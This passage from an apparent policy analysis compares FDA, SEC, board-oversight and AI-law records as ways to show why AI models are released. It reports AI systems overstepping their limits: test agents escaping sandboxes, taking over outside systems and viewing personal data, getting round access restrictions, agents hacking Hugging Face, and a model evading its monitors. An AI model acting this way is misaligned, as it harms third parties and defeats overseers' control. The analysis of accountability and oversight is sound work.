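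In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, calling this a significant step towards transparency. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, reported that every letter concerned a product the FDA later approved, and that most were already in the published approval files. The larger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future ones promptly.

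The FDA paused the new practice in April 2026, after about seven months. The pause came after a law firm, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned the agency to involve companies more and remove confidential material more fully. In July, days after officials confirmed the pause, the FDA posted another 14 letters, by Fierce Biotech's (2026) count. It had also proposed a rule to strengthen its authority to publish the letters and asked Congress to change the law. Eva Temkin, a lawyer, argued at an industry meeting in June that publishing letters about unapproved drugs violated the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS.

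On 2 October, the FDA wrote that it was "committed to being as forthcoming as possible" about the science behind its decisions. Six weeks later, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have stopped releasing complete response letters again. A policy that depends on an agency's current leaders is easy to suspend, and an AI company could even more easily suspend a voluntary promise to publish its refusals.

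Publication seems to have affected companies while it lasted. Analysts told BioSpace, for *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, that companies had become more forthcoming in their own announcements. This is opinion and not a repeat of Lurie's count, but it is plausible, because a company has less to gain from leaving out the FDA's main objection if investors can read it in the FDA's letter. Lawyers at the firm Debevoise soon warned clients about this in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026).

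### What AI developers could copy

An AI developer could adopt much of the FDA's paperwork right away. The table separates the parts that would work within a company from those that need an outside party.

| Feature of the drug file | Could a developer adopt it alone? | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist reviews, finished before the decision | Yes | Reviewers who don't work for the seller |
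| A signed memo with reasons | Yes | A check on whether the stated reasons were the real ones |
| Written dissent and a right of appeal | Partly | Somebody to hear the appeal who doesn't answer to the same leaders |
| Published reasons for refusals | Yes | Proof that the list of refusals is complete |
| A record of every test planned | Partly | An outside body that receives the plans before testing |
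| A second account to compare with the company's | No | An outside author with full access |
| The power to refuse | No | A regulator, if a law creates one |

OpenAI already documents its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and reasoning, so the first two rows would mainly require it to publish more of what it has. But reviewers may write blander memos if they expect journalists or plaintiffs' lawyers to read them. FDA reviewers work under the same pressure. Unger still wrote 27 pages against his superior's decision, but he was a senior official appealing under written rules. The reviewer who asked Borio for anonymity was evidently less comfortable. Staff at an AI company often own shares whose value depends on the launch, which gives them another reason to keep quiet.

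Outside testers can supply part of a second account, as SecureBio did for GPT-6.2 Astra. But a study like Lurie's needs a second document from someone who knows the reasons for the decision, and outside testers usually don't.

The hardest feature of drug approval to copy is that a drug stays off the market by default until the FDA approves it. A company without convincing evidence therefore can't sell its drug. An AI developer can generally release a model unless it decides not to, so missing evidence may have no consequences for the developer, however well it documents the gap.

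A regulator's independence also has limits. Patients' families and members of Congress pressed the FDA to approve eteplirsen, and Califf had to consider whether Sarepta's financial trouble had influenced Woodcock. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* reports that he accepted her statement that it had not. Even so, the FDA's revenue did not depend on the drug, and refusals are a normal part of its work. Eglovitch reports that 37% of drugs and biological products received a complete response letter between 2018 and 2022. An FDA reviewer who finds a serious problem therefore has good reason to think the agency might act on it.

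AI developers might object that they can't work at the FDA's pace. The eteplirsen review took almost 15 months, and several of the models in the cases above followed their predecessors within weeks. But much of the review was spent waiting for new data and arguing about how to interpret them. When the last dystrophin measurements were due, Woodcock planned for her staff to review them in four business days, though Unger's team had asked for six.

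## Company and securities law: disclosure before the sale and records of the board

The Securities Act of 1933 bars companies from selling shares to the public by default, much as American law does with drugs. A company must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the statement must take effect. Most of the statement is the prospectus, in which the company tells investors about its business and its risks. The company therefore has to write its disclosure before the sale, when SEC staff can still question it.

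### Questions before the sale

SEC staff who review a draft registration statement send the company a comment letter with questions and objections, and the company replies and amends the draft. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process*, the company may ask the SEC to declare the statement effective once it has resolved every comment. The staff have published these letters and replies since May 2005. The SEC (2011) cut the minimum wait between the end of a review and publication from 45 days to 20 business days.

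Groupon, which sold discount vouchers, changed its draft prospectus under questioning from SEC staff before it sold any shares to the public. In 2011 it wanted to show investors a measure of profit that left out much of its marketing cost, but it dropped the measure after the staff objected. It also stopped counting the money it passed on to merchants as its own revenue, which cut its 2010 revenue from $713 million to $313 million. Readers can learn from the correspondence, but not from the final prospectus, which objection preceded which change.

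Some drafts are so poor that SEC staff put off reviewing them until the company has fixed them. In the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018), the staff announced that they would also publish the letters they send about such drafts.

But the SEC judges only the disclosure. A company may sell shares in a terrible business if it describes the business properly, and the cover of every prospectus carries a warning that the SEC has not approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy. It is a crime to tell investors that it has. Some American states used to review the investment itself and block offerings they considered too risky. Such reviews can go badly wrong. In 1980, Massachusetts kept its residents from buying into Apple's first sale of shares.

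A reviewer of system cards with the SEC's powers could make a developer state which test result would have stopped a release. If the developer honestly answered that none would have, the reviewer would have to accept the card, but customers would at least know this.

### How much the warnings tell investors

Since 2005, the SEC has also required most listed companies to describe their main risks in each annual report. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) studied the rule's first years and found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Investors seemed to respond to the disclosures, which were associated with more volatile share prices and lower company values. The results suggest that these sections contain real information, although the study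 can't show that the warnings caused the differences in volatility and value.

But investors don't always read them. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared American companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording tended to do worse afterwards. The best of the many strategies they tested was to bet against companies that had changed their risk section and buy those that had hardly changed it. This would have earned 1.88% a month after adjusting for common risks, while simpler versions earned well under 1%. Prices barely moved when the reports came out, so the bad news was public for months before most investors acted on it.

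Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, and became more repetitive and less specific. Risk factor disclosures were one of the main causes of the growth. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary when the risk section is longer than 15 pages, and told companies to put generic risks under a separate heading at the end.

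These findings are reasonably consistent with each other. If most of a document is boilerplate, the informative part is what the company changed. Readers of system cards can likewise compare each card with the previous one. When Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the Fable 5.1 card, readers learned more from the change than they would have from either label alone. This comparison is much harder when a developer redesigns its tests for each model.

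The studies measure what investors could learn about companies, but not whether writing down a risk changed any company's behavior, which is closer to what we want to know about system cards.

### Warnings about things that had already happened

A company can also mislead investors with a warning that is literally true. In March 2018, Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that such problems could occur. In its next two quarterly reports, it said its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault in October, and shareholders sued.

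In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for the western states let the main claims proceed because describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. Google had fixed the fault by then, but the court thought investors could still care about it because the business depended on users' trust. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, so no jury decided whether it had deceived investors.

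The same court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook had warned in early 2017 that outsiders could gain improper access to users' data, although it had known since 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning was about future harm to its business, which had not yet suffered. The court allowed the claim to proceed, over a dissent. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the case. The 2023 ruling therefore still binds federal courts in California, where most of the large American AI developers are based, but courts elsewhere may disagree.

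The court's position is more convincing than Facebook's where the past event is serious and the company knows about it, because "this could happen" then implies that it hasn't. Facebook still had a fair point, since most readers understand a risk factor as a statement about the future, and listing every past incident beside every warning would make the document even longer.

Developers have the same choice of wording in system cards. If OpenAI had written only that GPT-6 Sol "may" work around access restrictions, without reporting that it did so in 28% of cases in one test, the statement would have been true, but a customer would probably have assumed the behaviour was rare or untested. A developer might reply, much as Facebook did, that misbehaviour in an artificial test is not harm to a customer. That justifies describing the test as artificial, but not leaving out the result. The developer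 could state both what it knows and what it doesn't by writing, "The model did this in 28% of trials in a simulated environment, and may do it in ordinary use."

Readers of the card also cannot tell from the word "may" whether the people who approved the release had a finding or only a concern.

### Reasons given at the time

A government agency can lose in court because it gave the wrong reasons for a decision it was entitled to make. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other owners, basing its order on what it believed was a settled rule from earlier court cases. The Supreme Court found that those cases did not establish such a rule. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order on a new ground, the agency's experience of reorganisations,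 but the Court refused to consider it because courts judge an order by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it.

The SEC reconsidered the case, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in 1947. So the rule stopped the agency from replacing its reasons in court, but it didn't change what happened to the managers' shares.

Even a reason written down at the time may not be the real one. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the census would include a citizenship question and said the Justice Department had requested it to help enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question much earlier and that the Commerce Department had solicited the request. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. The court could doubt Ross's published memo,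 which looked like a good decision record, only because the challengers had obtained internal emails.

Neither case binds AI companies, which generally don't owe the public reasons for releasing a product. But the cases suggest that a developer could be asked to keep to the reasons it wrote down before the release and, separately, to let somebody compare those reasons with its internal messages.

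### Minutes that don't mention safety

Courts sometimes examine how a company's directors dealt with safety. Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system to monitor the company's most important risks.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder had used a legal right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes, which contained no regular discussion of food safety. The board had no committee for food safety and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received several alarming test results, but the board had apparently heard mainly good news. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed.

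A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss it regularly. The judge also faulted the directors because Boeing had publicly described oversight that the board's records did not support. Readers of a system card have no board records to check it against. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Blue Bell's case also ended in a settlement.

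The judges in these cases reasonably drew a conclusion from silence, because one would expect a board's minutes to record its discussion of a deadly risk. Silence about dissent in a system card shows much less, since developers don't normally report dissent there.

Minutes could therefore provide information that the cards leave out. If a board's safety committee asks for a delay, as Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's did twice, properly kept minutes should show when the committee asked, what it had read and how management replied. Shareholders can sometimes get such minutes, but the public usually sees them only if they come out in a lawsuit.

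Delaware's rule is also easy to satisfy. Directors are liable if they make no real attempt to monitor a risk or if they ignore clear warnings. Directors who read a bad test result, discuss it for an hour and approve the launch anyway will normally avoid liability, because courts defer to business decisions made in good faith. A careful lawyer can also make sure that every set of minutes mentions "safety", which would protect the directors whether or not the discussion could have changed anything.

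### Challenge from inside a bank

Bank regulators have come closer to asking for a decision that a critic could change. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued guidance on the models banks use for tasks such as pricing loans. They expected a bank to validate and approve a model before relying on it, and to document it well enough for an outsider to understand. They also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people competent and independent enough to find a model's faults and influential enough to get them fixed. A safety team would not meet the last condition if nobody had to act on its reports.

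Regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The replacement still emphasises documentation and effective challenge but is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, stated that the new version contains no "enforceable standards" and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

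The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It covers a conventional program that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that advises the applicants. Banks may well apply the practices in the 2011 guidance to their chatbots anyway, but that guidance is no longer a current standard for AI. Effective challenge is still useful for judging a developer's internal review, because it includes the reviewer's power to get something changed.

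### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft registration statement for SEC review on 1 June 2026 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, on 26 October. The statement took effect on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) expected trading to begin the next day. The SEC had some version of the document for 170 days before the sale, and the public had one for 23 days. By comparison, OpenAI published some of its safety results two days before it launched GPT-6 Astra.

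*Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the risk section takes up about 94 pages, longer than in the confidential draft. SEC staff may have asked for more, but Anthropic also had new incidents from the summer to describe. The comment letters could show why the section grew, and the staff can publish them from about 17 December, counting from the date the statement took effect.

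Anthropic disclosed some specific facts about testing. Almazora reports that four of Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a mistake had left the environment connected to the internet. One early version found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed somebody's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations before release and paused riskier kinds of training. The finding changed what the company did, although one change was to do less testing.

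Anthropic also disclosed that it had put off the main training of its next large model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. It warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors. These passages don't specify the test result that would cause a pause or stop a release. Investors have good reason to want that information, because a rule that could keep the company's next flagship off the market affects what its shares are worth.

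Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from the Alphabet and Facebook cases. The company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" and that its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop dangerous weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It was more tentative about its own tests, warning that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). That wording would be inaccurate if the ability had already declined.

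Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. Prospectuses generally have this limit, because a company has to tell investors what could affect the value of their shares, and a harm that falls entirely on other people may not affect that value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and concludes that it will not slow down on its own.

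On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay. The delay is costly, which makes the stated motive more believable, but by Amodei's account it isn't an example of a specific finding changing a plan.

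### Whether investors could sue over a system card

A company is liable for a materially false statement in its registration statement even if it made the mistake honestly. System cards are separate documents, so this rule doesn't normally apply to them. The SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, can cover any public statement that would matter to investors, but investors who sue under it must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

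Investors can base a securities fraud claim on a technical document. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), a federal appeals court held that advertisements for an epilepsy drug in medical journals could qualify, because financial analysts might use them to value the company. The investors eventually lost because they couldn't show that the company had been reckless about the drug's dangers. A system card for a company's main product is probably at least as useful to an analyst as a drug advertisement.

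The fraud rule already covered private sales of Anthropic's shares. The listing makes lawsuits much more practical, because courts presume that people who buy on an efficient public market relied on the price, and so indirectly on the company's public statements. Alphabet has been in this position with its Gemini cards all along. There is also some evidence that investors care about safety announcements. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay. But one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and Amodei's essay also called for regulation, which could have moved the price.

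So a false test score in one of Anthropic's cards could now lead to an expensive lawsuit. Omissions carry less risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone does not break the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, unless the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. A developer can therefore leave the decision-maker, the alternatives and the dissent out of a card without much risk under this rule. Leaving them out may even be safer. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that regulators had already used its disclosures as grounds for "heightened scrutiny" compared with less transparent competitors.

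In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the Supreme Court reasoned that a company's statement that it believes its conduct is lawful can mislead investors, even if the belief is sincere, when the company doesn't mention that its own lawyers advised the opposite. Several courts have since applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5. "We judge that the safeguards are sufficient" is also an opinion. If a listed developer wrote that in a system card after overruling its own safety reviewers, investors might have a case, provided they could obtain the reviewers' advice. A developer that published only the test scores would take less risk.

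## What AI law requires developers to write, and when

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. When Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late in 2025, before the law took effect, critics could accuse it only of breaking voluntary promises.

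The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer "deploys" a model by letting outsiders use it, unless those outsiders are mainly helping to develop or test it. So calling a release a "preview", as Google did, wouldn't postpone the deadline. The card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the model's launch in July 2026, which seems too late unless SpaceXAI had already published the information elsewhere or the date is that of a revision.

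### Four laws compared

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and repeat much of California's law. The table is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

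| Law | What a large developer must write | By when | Who sees it | Must it give reasons for release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use | Model report by deployment; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The public, except for the summaries, which go to the state's emergency office | No | $1 million per violation |
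| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule for summaries | The public, except for the summaries, which go to a new state office | No, but the office can add reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Model report by deployment; framework and audits from 2028 | The public sees a redacted audit report; the auditor sees the unredacted documents | No, but the auditor must explain any material breach | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
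| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | A safety framework and a model report | Model report by the time the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states require a developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. The developer doesn't have to explain why those results justified a release. Its framework must describe how it reviews the assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", but this is a general procedure, which a developer can publish without disclosing what happened when it reviewed a particular model.

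The state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI could have left GPT-6 Luna's scores for teenagers' emotional reliance out of its card without breaking these laws.

Some of the information goes only to officials. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it exempts these summaries from public records requests. System cards cover internal use late, if at all. But a summary of an assessment does not record the decision to let staff use the model, and on a three-month schedule it may arrive well after they have started.

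SB 53 may also lead employees to put their objections to a release in writing. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report a serious danger or a breach of the law. The company must update the employee monthly and share the reports and its responses with its directors at least quarterly. An employee who thinks a release broke the framework can therefore create a dated record that the board will see, though the public probably won't.

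Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first that any state has required. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on what it finds. It can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. An audit could therefore cover the files on a release decision, and the auditor could check whether anyone had read the test results before the decision.

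The audit is yearly, however, so it will usually come after the release. The auditor also checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the release was wise. For example, a chief executive can overrule the safety reviewers and still comply with the framework if it allows this.

### The European model report

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a decision record. A developer that follows it must write a Safety and Security Model Report with a section on its reasons for going ahead. In that section, it must justify in detail why it considers the model's remaining risks acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision, including whether outsiders' views informed it.

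The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A developer can submit the full version a little after the model goes on the market if it first sends an interim one containing its reasons. The public gets a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so most people can't read the report itself, which is the better record.

The second part of the section, on when the justification would fail, could be the most useful. A developer's claim that "the safeguards are sufficient" is hard to prove false later. If the developer adds that this will no longer hold once users can get round its biology filters in under an hour, officials can check whether that has happened. OpenAI says it will update a model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined", for example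 by a serious incident. It will also consider every six months whether its most capable models need an update.

The developer still writes its own account, and the Code can't guarantee that the reasons it gives were the real ones. The Commission can ask for more information and fine a company that misleads it, so inventing reasons is riskier than in a voluntary card. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch, and probably can't study it closely beforehand if it arrives on launch day.

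The fines are also much larger than in the United States. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and then cut both by 90%.

### One framework for the law and another for the company

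OpenAI and Anthropic both responded by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal requirements.

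This makes sense because companies would be more reluctant to experiment with their own policies if every ambitious sentence could lead to a fine. The laws also use definitions that don't match the companies' own.

The separation also affects which promises a state can enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. OpenAI says this document meets "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. If California accepts the distinction, OpenAI could break a more demanding promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating this part of the law. It would still be liable for a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

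The Frontier Governance Framework contains at least one firm commitment. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy it without adding safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. Breaking this commitment can now cost the company up to $1 million in California, whereas in a voluntary policy it would be only a promise. However, OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and it makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which an official would find it hard to prove wrong.

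A company can also change its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and publish the change up to 30 days after making it. The text of the law doesn't require the company to judge the model by the old version too.

### The disputes so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards to keep it from deceiving people or sabotaging research. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for a model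 with that rating.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that the model could work alone for long periods. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

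Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. This is a fair criticism even if OpenAI's reading was right. The company published its interpretation in the document that announced the result, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had read the rule that way before it had a model the rule might apply to. Internal documents from January could show whether it had.

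California's attorney general, the only official who can sue under SB 53, declined to confirm or deny an investigation. No public finding about GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, so the accusation remains unresolved.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, over the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of the three. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments.

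That reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, because the top tier in the newer framework closely resembles the Critical threshold in the older one, and OpenAI had announced that Astra met it. The reply works less well for loss of control, where a model reaches the second tier partly by being able to "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to try, so a reader would want to know whether that was enough for the second tier.

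OpenAI's best defence may be that it promised to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessments that a company makes under its framework, so if OpenAI never assigned a tier, it may have had none to publish. But it would then have to explain how it had followed its framework, in which reviewing the tiers comes before accepting the remaining risk. Developers can publish awkward results of this kind, as Anthropic did when it included the inconclusive result on harmful manipulation in its Fable 5.1 card.

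The largest case is about testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the company's agents took part. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law also covers breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still come into the case.

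SB 53 didn't cover the attack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most kinds of reportable incident require that someone was hurt or that a catastrophic risk caused harm. The agents got into five customer datasets, which is serious but far below that threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

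The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and no court has tested the allegations yet. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If a judge orders the company to hand over more, outsiders could learn much more about its internal decisions from the case than from any of the reports that SB 53 requires.

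### Bills that would let the government refuse

None of the four laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, though the EU can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could file one even if its test results were alarming.

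In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California later enacted SB 53, which the State Assembly's analysis calls "very light-touch" by comparison. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the amended RAISE Act doesn't include it.

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would let the federal government block a dangerous model. None of them was law as of 4 December 2026, when Transformer reviewed them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would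 put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If a regulator could refuse a release, the developer's report would become an application. In the earlier worked example, a developer that was 90% sure its model was safe would gain 10 if it was right and lose 50 if it was wrong, so it would have released the model untested. If the regulator also counts the harm to other people and puts the loss at 100, an untested release is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the regulator would refuse it.

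The developer therefore needs evidence that a weak test can't provide. With the test that caught only 15% of unsafe models, about 9.5% of the models that pass are unsafe. The regulator's limit is 9.1%, so the regulator refuses even a model that passes. With the test that caught 80%, the figure is 2.4%, and the regulator approves. A company that could once ignore its tests now has a commercial reason to make them stronger. Drug companies likewise run expensive trials because regulators refuse drugs without them.

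### Delay, competence and capture

The usual objection to a review before release is delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1, so a review lasting several months could finish after the model it covered had been replaced. Delay can also make people less safe if the new model is better at finding software flaws before attackers do. But SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, so useful outside testing can be done in a few weeks. A law could also set a deadline for the review or allow a limited release during it.

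The regulator's competence is a harder problem. Anthropic's tests became so easy for its models that it had to rely partly on a survey of its staff, and a new regulator would know less about the models than those staff did. The regulator wouldn't need to invent every test, since drug regulators mostly judge trials that companies run, but drug regulators have decades of experience with what a convincing trial looks like. If nobody has a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones, the regulator in the example would have to refuse every model or approve models on weak evidence.

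A regulator can come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. An AI regulator would need to hire from the few companies that understand these models, and its staff might hope to return to them. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. Companies with big compliance departments may welcome rules that slow down smaller rivals, which is a reason for some suspicion when OpenAI asks for a stricter law. The $500 million revenue threshold reduces this problem for start-ups, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models.

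Politicians could also misuse the power by holding back a company they dislike. The danger is real, but they already have some of that power informally, since OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A federal agency that refused a model under a statute would normally have to give its reasons, and the company could challenge those reasons in court.

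## What a document would need in order to show that a finding mattered

Until a law makes a regulator explain its decisions about AI models, any record of why a model was released will come from its developer. A developer that wanted outsiders to believe a bad result could have stopped its launch would need about a page of facts that system cards usually leave out, rather than a longer card. It would have to write some of those facts down before it knew the results.

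### What the page should contain

| Item | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The test plan, with its date and any results staff had already seen | Choosing the tests or the main measure to suit the scores |
| The decision rule | Deciding afterwards that a bad score was acceptable |
| The exact checkpoint and safeguards tested | Reassurance that really comes from a different version |
| The results as first received, with every later correction | Rerunning or regrading a test until the score improves |
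| The options considered | Treating the launch as settled and debating only the details |
| The name or post of the person who decided | A "we" that hides a disagreement between the safety group and its bosses |
| Dissent, and the reply to it | Apparent agreement that exists only because nobody wrote down the objections |
| What changed, compared with the plan before the result | A claim that testing "informed" a launch that went ahead exactly as planned |
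| The result that would have led to another choice | A test that could only ever have ended in release |
| A public list of models refused, delayed or withdrawn | Judging a developer only by the models it released |

The plan has to mention earlier results because developers test checkpoints months before a release. A company could look at those scores, pick a limit that the model will comfortably meet, and truthfully say that it set the limit before the final test.

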